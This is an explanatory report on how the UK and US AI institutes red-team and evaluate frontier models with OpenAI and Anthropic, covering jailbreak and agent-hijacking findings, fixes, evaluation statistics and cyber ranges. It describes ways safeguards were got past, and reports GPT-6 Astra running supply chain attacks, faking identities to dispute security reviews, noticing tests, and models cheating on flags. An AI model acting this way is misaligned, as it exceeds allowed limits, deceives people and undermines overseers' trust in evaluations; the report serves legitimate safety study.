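UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, usually when a problem came up, and OpenAI's engineers built special configurations so the evaluators could follow up particular results. The second attack is essential because a developer can easily block the example in a report without fixing the underlying weakness, and a tester who knows the original attack will try similar ones.

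UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says it responded by fixing software flaws in the product, correcting how the system enforced OpenAI's policies, and training its classifiers further to address some weaknesses. It does not break the reports down by severity or say whether any led to no change.

UK AISI's end-to-end testing of the whole product led to software fixes. It found configuration errors that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. A better classifier would not have helped, because the content was never flagged. A laboratory test of the classifier alone would probably have missed these errors.

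OpenAI also reused the attacks as tests. It measured its monitors against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, some by hand and some with automated methods, and worked to improve the monitors' performance. When testing GPT-6 Astra a year later, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger over the summer. By the end, universal attacks on it required sophisticated techniques, and developing one would set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably lose the account before succeeding. This prediction is an inference from the number of flags, because UK AISI worked with the banning system off, and it depends on OpenAI acting on the flags. A patient attacker might also spread the attempts over many accounts.

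### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work with OpenAI that July was closer to traditional hacking. An agent such as ChatGPT Agent reads web pages and acts on websites where its user is logged in, so an attacker who takes control of the agent can do what the user could. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team then attacked the released version.

The team found two previously unreported vulnerabilities. OpenAI says that, under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using for that session and to impersonate the user on other sites where they had logged in.

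According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless because other protections in the product stood in the way. CyberScoop attributes that belief to OpenAI's engineers instead. CAISI then found it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, a prompt injection aimed at an agent. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

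That belief was mistaken, whoever held it. A conventional security team might have dismissed the two flaws as minor, and a team that studied only hijacking might have assumed the other protections would contain it. CAISI had people from both fields, and they used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

The repair was probably quick because a software error has a definite location, and an engineer who finds it can often correct it the same day. A classifier that misses disguised requests needs new examples, more training and a check that it has not started to block legitimate biology students. One business day is therefore a poor guide to how long the biological fixes took, and OpenAI does not give times for those.

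CAISI attacked the product after its release, so users were exposed to the flaws from launch until they were fixed. The exercise, which OpenAI called a preliminary step, showed that early access alone does not guarantee early discovery, because the evaluators needed time to learn the system before they could break it.

### Anthropic's work with both governments

Anthropic's collaboration with CAISI and UK AISI started with consultations and grew into continuing access at several stages of development. Both tested successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get round the safeguards, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Their job was to break the classifiers, but government experts can also help build a safeguard, as they did with the nuclear classifier described in Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through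 public-private partnership*.

Testers could work in stages because Anthropic supplied versions that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. They would develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to progressively stronger defences. The helpful-only versions also gave them a baseline for scoring. If a jailbreak produces a vague or mistaken answer, testers can compare it with the helpful-only model's answer to judge how much the attacker gained. Anthropic and the testers were in daily contact during critical phases.

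Some of the weaknesses that Anthropic reports led to more extensive fixes than others. Misleading text could get past early classifiers, and Anthropic patched this. Testers also disguised harmful requests in various ways, so Anthropic improved its detection to recognise harmful content whatever its form. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that a patch would not have removed, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks.

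That redesign is the strongest example of what a joint programme can change. Companies rarely rebuild a working product because of one bug report. Anthropic had given its testers information about the architecture, so they could test the structure itself. The company would have found a redesign harder to accept from evaluators who had seen only the public product and could not show where the fault lay.

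Anthropic was still addressing at least one finding when it published its account in September 2025. The government testers had built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak, step by step, until it became an effective universal one, and the company was using the result to strengthen its defences. Automation reduces the skill and patience that an attack requires. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so such attacks remained possible after the 2025 fixes.

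Anthropic also credits the two institutes with questioning its reasoning about risk. They pressed it on what evidence its threat models needed, how it would monitor a model after release and how fast it could respond. Anthropic sees their work as a complement to public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw. Bounties bring in reports from many people, and a specialist team with deep access finds the subtle attacks.

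### GPT-6 Astra before release

In 2026 evaluators increasingly asked what a model might do without a malicious user. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a task when it had difficulty. It based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

UK AISI gave Astra a hard cyber security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be available by accident. The model could keep trying to solve the exercise, or it could carry out a supply chain attack by tampering with outside software that the exercise relied on and that other people would install. Other language models simulated the result of every action Astra took, and the test was not connected to any outside system. As in its capability tests, UK AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that would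 normally block such behaviour.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

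OpenAI had published different counts for the same evaluation on 3 September, the day it released Astra. In those counts, the model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 29.2% that UK AISI published on 28 September evidently comes from another set of runs or another way of counting. The steep fall in OpenAI's counts suggests that anyone who deploys such a model can prevent much of this behaviour by stating the limits clearly. However, a company that ran a million tasks as likely to lead to misbehaviour as these would still see thousands of failures at a rate of 0.4%.

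An evaluator with an ordinary account would have missed most of this. The classifiers are meant to block such attacks, so the evaluator would probably have seen interrupted runs and not learned how the model behaves when a filter fails. The evaluator also could not have read Astra's raw reasoning, which showed UK AISI that the model had considered which targets were in bounds and attacked the others anyway. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes went ahead, in some cases after noting that the reply was probably automated. Without the reasoning, these runs could have looked like honest misunderstandings.

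The reasoning also revealed the test's main weakness. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real settings. UK AISI thought this was possible but did not find it reassuring, because other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real incidents.

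OpenAI's in-house tests gave the opposite result. In one, the company hid a tempting target in the software around an extremely hard exercise and counted how often each model attacked it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Both results may be correct, because the temptations differed and a supply chain attack takes a long series of skilled steps, so Sol may have attempted attacks that it failed to complete. Even so, anyone who relied on OpenAI's test alone would have judged Astra too favourably.

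It is harder to say what OpenAI fixed because of the finding. It released Astra on schedule and monitored all outside use of the model with tools for misaligned behaviour, but it had developed that monitoring system from the one it used internally. Its summary of UK AISI's findings lists no change to the model in response. The test produced a valuable public warning, but no documented fix like those of 2025.

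### Testing without seeing the data

Deep access requires trust that sometimes neither the developer nor the government can give. Suppose a government laboratory wants to test a developer's secret model with a set of secret questions. Either the developer runs the test and sees the questions, or the laboratory runs it and the developer must hand over the weights. Leaked questions lose much of their value, because a model trained on them can recite the answers without having the skill being tested.

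The Astra system card reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built from known flaws in browser software. OpenAI suspects that prior exposure inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended.

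Evaluators can also keep the test questions hidden. In August 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models in an isolated environment, on datasets they cannot have seen. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme starts with image analysis in three domains, including quantum science. This approach protects the test but does little for a developer that wants to keep its model private.

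Under its agreement with OpenMined, CAISI will use software that includes PySyft. Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes PySyft as a way to analyse data without seeing or copying it. Usually, a researcher writes a program and sends it to the organisation that holds the data, which checks the program, runs it on its own computers and returns only the result. For instance, an evaluator could study a company's records of how customers misuse a model, without reading anyone's conversations.

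A test with two secrets needs more, because whoever runs the program could look at the other side's contribution. Confidential computing offers a solution in hardware. Some processors have a secure enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor can also issue a cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. A joint test would then work as follows:

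1. The developer and the government agree on a test program and inspect it.
2. Each side checks the proof that the enclave is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends in its model and the government its questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

The inspection in the first step is important because a dishonest partner could write a program that leaks part of the model or the questions by hiding it in what looks like a score. Both sides must also trust the maker of the processor, and large models need a lot of protected computing power.

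CAISI's project is still research. NIST announced no results with the agreement, and its list of possible uses included workforce and productivity studies as well as cases where national security requires secrecy. The method suits some tests much better than others. A fixed set of questions with automatic marking could run in an enclave. UK AISI's biological work could not easily have done so, because its testers read design documents, changed their attacks as they learned and talked to the engineers every week. The fixes of 2025 came from testers who were allowed to see details of the systems they tested, though confidential computing may be enough for routine measurements.

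### Could a real attacker do the same?

A sceptic can object that deep access makes the results unrealistic, because no criminal will receive OpenAI's design documents, read its monitors' reasoning or have the banning system turned off. A flaw that only a privileged tester can find might never harm anyone, and working on it takes engineers' time away from the crude tricks that people use every day.

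OpenAI concedes that UK AISI had tools and conditions that real attackers lack, and that some of the failures it found would be much harder for attackers to discover. The same caution applies to capability tests. When OpenAI's models broke into UK AISI's simulated company network, the institute pointed out that a real attacker would first have to get into a network and then "avoid or outpace" the defenders, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

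Giving evaluators inside knowledge of a product's safeguards mostly changes how quickly they find flaws that are already there. A government team has only a handful of people and a few weeks, while many more attackers can keep searching for as long as the product exists. Inside knowledge helps the team find more of the flaws before launch. Secrets also leak, through employees, stolen laptops or patient guessing, so a safeguard that works only while its design is secret is fragile. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know how a system works.

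The objection is stronger when it concerns which flaws to fix first. If a tester needed the monitor's reasoning to develop an attack, the developer should know how hard the same attack would be from an ordinary account before deciding how urgent the repair is. UK AISI's observation about moderation flags was an estimate of that difficulty. The best practice is to give testers every advantage while they look for flaws, then measure how hard each flaw is to exploit under ordinary conditions.

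The objection largely fails for Astra's supply chain attacks, because the model needed no attacker to carry them out. Its filters were off, but developers also run models without filters in their own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of one such test and attacked another company.

### Who reports the successes

Nearly everything known about the fixes made in 2025 comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts on 12 September. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short statement published a day later, confirms that the institute had deep access, including to non-public tools, and refers readers to the companies for the details. OpenAI also wrote the public account of UK AISI's favourable verdict on OpenAI's safeguards.

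Both parties benefit from reporting success, because it makes the company look careful and the institute look worth its budget. Their accounts may still be true, and some of the details are awkward enough to be credible. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to announce that half of the attacks on its new product had worked, though a flaw is easier to admit once it is fixed. The general claims that safeguards became stronger deserve more caution, because the companies chose which findings to describe.

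Evidence from other sources is thinner but points to improvement. In December 2025 the British government reported that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also says that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The figure comes from a government praising its own institute, and it does not separate the effect of joint testing from that of the developers' other work. OpenAI alone, for example, had commissioned more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards.

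Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cyber security, told CyberScoop that in his experience commercial models get harder to jailbreak with each release. He had no part in the programmes, and this was an impression rather than a measurement. He also found coding models less careful than chatbots about the purpose of a request.

Developers can also choose how prominently to report a bad result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra contrasted the model's good behaviour with Sol's but left out UK AISI's findings, which appeared in the much longer system card. Socket sells protection against supply chain attacks, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the omission.

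Outsiders could judge the programmes better if the parties published how long each serious reported flaw took to fix and whether the fix withstood a second attack. OpenAI has given a repair time only for the two ChatGPT Agent flaws. Neither company's 2025 account includes retest results for any particular fix.

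## How evaluation methods come to be shared

Two evaluators can test the same model, make no mistakes and still report different results. In September 2026, OpenAI and UK AISI reached opposite conclusions about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour because their tests tempted it to misbehave in different ways. To check findings from a developer or another government, a government must be able to tell whether differences in results come from the models or the tests. That requires some agreement on method, and the institutes have gone further by sharing software, test questions and sometimes whole evaluations.

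### What must match

The choice of tasks can determine an evaluation's result. Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's attacks failed against fully hardened targets. But Astra broke into UK AISI's Zero Energy network, which the institute also called hardened. Both findings can be correct, because the two teams tested Astra on different targets and "hardened" has no agreed definition.

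The evaluators must also test the same version of the model. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, and copies of an open-weight model can differ between hosts. Some hosts save money by storing the weights less precisely or accepting shorter inputs, which can make the model perform worse. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network of AI institutes (NAAIMES) advises evaluators to record the version, the host and every relevant setting, including whether safeguards were on.

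Access to software tools can greatly improve a model's test score. In 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The model scored well below human experts on its own, but above them when it could use bioinformatics software (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Computing budgets vary even within one institute. UK AISI's February 2026 estimate of how fast models' hacking ability was growing assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The limit on one of its simulated company networks is 100 million. UK AISI has found that raising these limits changes models' scores, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move.

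The number of attempts matters because many evaluators count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in N attempts, a measure called pass@N. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. A model that succeeds 30% of the time therefore scores 30% with one attempt and about 97% with ten.

Evaluators find it harder to agree on a scoring rule when models cheat, and UK AISI found cheating in every model it checked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains that many of the institute's cyber tasks require the model to find a flag, a hidden string of text that proves it got in, while following set rules and an intended route. Suppose a model finds 40 flags within the rules in 100 runs and another 14 by cheating. An evaluator who counts every flag reports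 54%, one who treats cheating as failure reports 40%, and one who discards the runs with cheating reports 47%. The best rule depends on the purpose of the test. Looking up the answer online gives no evidence of a model's hacking ability, but a real intruder would use a shortcut that the designers had missed.

NAAIMES distinguishes between scoring answers, which evaluators should always do in the same way, and obtaining them, which may need to be done differently for different models. A prompt written for one model may confuse another, so an evaluator who wants to know the most each model can do has to adjust the prompts for each.

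Those adjustments can inflate the result if the evaluator keeps changing the prompt until the score rises on the questions used for the final run. NAAIMES considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in the field. It suggests dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since a very large set would need a smaller share for tuning.

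### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. That November they published their first joint result, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. They ran "separate but complementary tests" (US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, 2024) and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. They also tested the previous Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview for comparison.

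Staff first ran the tests on development tasks and checked the results for faults that might limit the model's performance. They corrected the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set of tasks. They still found a few bugs in the final tasks.

Many of the tasks required the model to work as an agent. At each step the testing software sent it the task, a description of its tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model reasoned, proposed an action and received the result in the next prompt. Every model had the same number of attempts and messages.

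| Subject | CAISI's findings | UK AISI's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges; best other model 35% | Solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks in a set of 47, 32 of them private; best other model 29% |
| Software and AI development | Average score of 57% on improving machine-learning models; best other model 48% | 66% on software engineering, against 64%; 47% on general reasoning, against 35% |
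| Biology | Mostly well below human experts without tools | Not published |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |

The new Sonnet came slightly behind the best of the other models in the American cyber test and ahead in the British one. The apparent conflict is small, because the American gap was only one challenge out of 40. Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%) and the best of the other models solved 14 (35%).

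The institutes reported their averages with a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 tasks solved out of 40, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, nearly three times the gap. The British figure covers only tasks at one level of difficulty, so it cannot be used to correct or confirm the American one.

The evaluators had also tuned their agents to work especially well with the two versions of Sonnet. They wanted to avoid underestimating how much the new model had improved, and accepted that the tuning might create arbitrary differences in performance between Sonnet and OpenAI's models. They gave every model the same message budget without adjusting for price, and spent much less than it would cost to pay a person to do the tasks. Users with more time and money might therefore get more out of the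 new model.

US AISI and UK AISI stated that their findings did not show whether the model was safe to release. They had tested a pre-release version for a limited time, in a narrow range of subjects, and called the results preliminary.

On 18 December 2024 the institutes published a second joint pre-deployment evaluation, of OpenAI's o1. They had earlier results for comparison because they had used o1's preview version as a reference model in the Sonnet test.

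Separate tests let two teams cover more between them, and a faulty task in one set does not affect the other. But when their results differ, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the tasks and how much from the way each team ran them. A small set of tasks that both teams ran would have helped to show this.

### The network's exercises and guidance

The United States and Britain also belong to the wider international network, which they established in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

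In July 2025 UK AISI reported on a joint agent-testing exercise that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security threats. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first full guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers that three of the institutes published on open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI product rather than just the model inside it. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask what decision a test will inform, start with a cheap version and do more testing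 only if that finds something. Canada's institute argued for openness about purposes and methods, with "selective disclosure" to withhold dangerous details.

International agreement is so far firmest on the tests that are easiest to standardise. The guidance covers existing automated tests, mostly sets of questions that software can mark. It does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or a model's tendency to misbehave, or studies of how much a model helps a human. These produced most of the important findings of 2025 and 2026. NAAIMES says many of its recommendations also apply to agents, and its members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

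It also does not specify which steps a poorly funded evaluator may skip. This matters for smaller members, since running every task many times and checking the marking by hand would use much of their budget.

### A joint result on Kimi K3

By July 2026 the two institutes were publishing a single set of results. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which does not separate the British tests from the American ones.

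Kimi K3 attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network is a cyber range, where a model must carry out a chain of attacks rather than solve one puzzle. UK AISI turned to ranges partly because of the limits of tasks that ask for a single flag, according to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

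Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten runs. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not do so on any.

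The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals explain little of the gap. But because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the evaluators could run only a few tests on it. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

Because ExploitBench is public, some models may also have seen the flaws it includes during training, as OpenAI later suspected of Astra. That would usually raise a model's score, so it probably doesn't explain Kimi K3's poor result. But it could exaggerate the gap if the American models had seen more of the answers.

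CAISI and UK AISI evaluated GLM-5.2 separately, so comparing their results helps check their methods. CAISI (2026) judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. This agreement is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence for the methods if the two institutes worked together less closely.

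### What ten runs can show

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April 2026 and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that a later version finished it in six of ten, citing the AI Security Institute's May update. With so few attempts, the difference may be due to chance.

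A confidence interval shows how uncertain each rate is. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of runs. For an observed success rate p in n runs, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the top of the formula is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the bottom is 1.384, which gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. With p = 0.6, the top is 0.792 ± 0.359 and the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. Both versions could therefore have a true success rate of, say, 45%.

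Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. Two equally capable versions with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time, so the runs are only weak evidence of an improvement.

Kimi K3 succeeded once, which gives an interval of about 2% to 40% for its success rate. The best model in the same assessment succeeded seven times in ten, for an interval of 40% to 89%. The intervals overlap slightly, but if the two models had the same true success rate, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

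More runs would narrow the intervals. If the two Mythos versions kept succeeding 30% and 60% of the time over 50 runs each, the intervals would be 19–44% and 46–72% and no longer overlap. An evaluator would need roughly 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size with an ordinary statistical test.

Counting the steps a model completes also gets more information from the same runs, because an evaluator learns more from knowing that the model failed at step 31 than from knowing only that it failed. UK AISI has also released optstop, software that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

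Even with thousands of runs, the formula would not account for a change in the scaffolding or token limit between April and May, because it assumes that the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. Repeated attacks on one network also would not show how a model would perform on others. The standard errors of 2024 did cover that uncertainty, since they mainly reflected how the result might have changed with different tasks. A good estimate needs repeated runs on many networks, and building a network takes far longer than running a model on it.

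### Shared software and shared data

UK AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, in April 2024. It handles prompts, the tools a model may use, multi-turn conversations and grading by another model. The institute added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November and a toolkit for isolating agents in August 2025. In June 2026 it released more of its research software under the name Engineering Playbook. NAAIMES recommends Inspect alongside Moonshot, a Singaporean tool unrelated to Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3.

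With such software, evaluators can change one part of a test, such as the model, and keep the same questions and marking. An American evaluator can also repeat a British evaluator's run from the same code. The software records what the model received and what it did. NAAIMES advises keeping these logs in full, as well as the average scores, because evaluators can use the logs to see when a model failed for a trivial reason, such as putting a correct answer in the wrong format. CAISI and UK AISI have written a joint paper on how to read such logs.

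If shared marking software contains a mistake, however, every institute that uses it will make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. For the most important results, it is worth having a second team write its own version of the test.

Shared datasets pose a harder problem because a developer that helps to write the questions also knows them, so a high score from its own models is weaker evidence. Its involvement does let it spot unclear questions and repeat the test whenever it changes a model. Microsoft plans to develop shared datasets with CAISI. It also supports AILuminate, a set of safety and security tests from the non-profit MLCommons, and has announced work with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to extend it to more languages and cultures.

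NIST has taken the opposite approach with its AI Technology Evaluation, reported on 27 July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). This appears to be NIST's isolated testbed, which keeps its data from developers, so they have to trust that NIST's questions are fair.

### What stays secret

The institutes publish much of their software but keep many of the tests that run on it secret. In 2024, 32 of UK AISI's 47 cyber challenges were private, and the institute did not publish its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under Canada's idea of selective disclosure, evaluators would withhold details of jailbreaks and datasets on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Some of this material could directly help an attacker. The American threshold for covered frontier models goes further by using a classified benchmark.

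Other tests contain nothing dangerous, and evaluators keep them secret only so that models are not trained on them. A model trained on leaked questions might memorise the answers, or it might learn only the typical format and still do better on the test than on similar tasks elsewhere. This can happen without the developer intending it, because engineers who know that a government will use a particular test have a natural reason to prepare their models for it.

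A familiar test also makes it easier for a model to notice that it is being tested, as Astra often did. NAAIMES warns that a model may notice this without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Even private questions may end up in a developer's server logs when someone runs them on its model. UK AISI evidently worries about this. In a contract notice for new ranges, listed on the procurement site Stotles, the institute told suppliers not to try the task details on any model with logging. Suppliers also had to make the range work with Inspect, write a program to mark the results automatically, and provide a solution to every task to prove it was possible.

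But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. A developer that sees only a score cannot tell whether its model failed or the question was wrong, and it may not know what to fix. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and a few examples, and keep the remaining questions private until new ones replace them. The developer can then check how the test works, though it has to wait to see the questions its model got wrong.

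### Zero Energy and the price of a new test

A test can become easier for models even if it is kept secret. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes that no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. By late July, four closed models had. UK AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, and the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months. The designers planted a route for the model to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet, reports that the NCSC's review of the design found no complete route either.

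UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cybersecurity test range. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke through the range's defences at the first attempt. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. Perfect scores still leave some uncertainty, since the Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 starts at about 76%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and the difference between it and the newer models is far too large to be due to chance.

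The result also has limits that more runs would not remove. UK AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well with the simulation. The software updates dated from before September 2026, and the network had no cloud services, which most companies now use. Help Net Security explains that the router fault let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, and so reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Nobody yet knows whether the models would have succeeded without it.

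Mathur reports that UK AISI will strengthen the isolation in the next version and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Because these changes make it a different test, the institute will have to run both GPT-6.2 Astra and any new model on the corrected network to compare them. For that, it will need the developer's help to keep its access to GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

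GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so all 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. The larger expense was five months of work by people who know how to defend and attack networks.

The pace of progress makes that work harder to plan. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded the trend. At that rate, the tasks would more than double in length while a range like Zero Energy was being built. If designers set the difficulty to suit the best model available when they start, the test will be too easy by the time they finish. If they make it much harder, every model may fail for a while, and the results will do little to show which is better. If the range has no planted route, nobody can be sure that success is possible.

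Governments can save time by buying cyber ranges. SpecterOps, which helped to build Zero Energy, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. But a range is no longer a secret test if developers can buy it too. Governments could instead split the cost of private ranges, as the joint work on Kimi K3 suggests they might. More people would then know what the ranges contain, and a design mistake would affect several countries' results.

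An old range can stay useful for longer if evaluators record more than whether a model succeeds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $429. A defender would have had much less time to respond to the newer model.

Zero Energy had no human defenders, so the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as the NCSC warned in remarks reported by Infosecurity Magazine. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was better at finding and exploiting flaws. A range with active defenders might therefore stay difficult for longer than an undefended network with stronger security. It would cost more to run, because someone would have to provide the defenders, and two institutes could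 compare their results only if their defenders were equally good.

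## Exchanging staff and managing conflicts of interest

Building a test like Zero Energy takes people who can break into a company's network and people who know how to get the best out of a model. Few people can do both, and much of the knowledge involved is not written down. An engineer who has spent a year running models on long tasks may see from a log that a model failed because a tool was badly described, while a newcomer with the same software and log could easily conclude that the model lacked the skill.

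Developers and governments can share this kind of knowledge in four ways. A government can hire a developer's employee, or either side can lend staff to the other on secondment. Staff from both can form a joint team while keeping their own jobs. A developer can also host an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | What the person may see | What happens afterwards |
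|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hiring | The new employer | The new employer | Whatever the job requires, apart from matters the person must stay out of | Free to leave, within confidentiality and post-employment rules |
| Secondment | Usually the home employer, which the host may reimburse | The host, day to day | What the host and the secondment agreement allow | Returns to the home employer |
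| Joint team | Each side pays its own staff | Each side, under a shared plan | What the developer shares for the project | Stays in the same job |
| Embedded evaluator | Open to negotiation; ideally not the developer | Ideally the evaluator's own organisation | The models, records and staff that the developer makes available | Moves to other work, still bound by confidentiality |

### Hiring from developers

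Most of the people known to have moved into the two institutes, including former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff at UK AISI, were hired. A hired official takes instructions and a salary only from the government, so hiring creates the fewest conflicts of interest once the person has dealt with any remaining shares in their former employer.

Moving from a developer to a government is expensive for the employee, because developers pay far more and pay much of it in equity. The employee's knowledge of the developer's work also goes out of date. Someone who left a developer in January does not know how it trained the model it releases in December. Former employees keep their general skill at running and attacking models for much longer.

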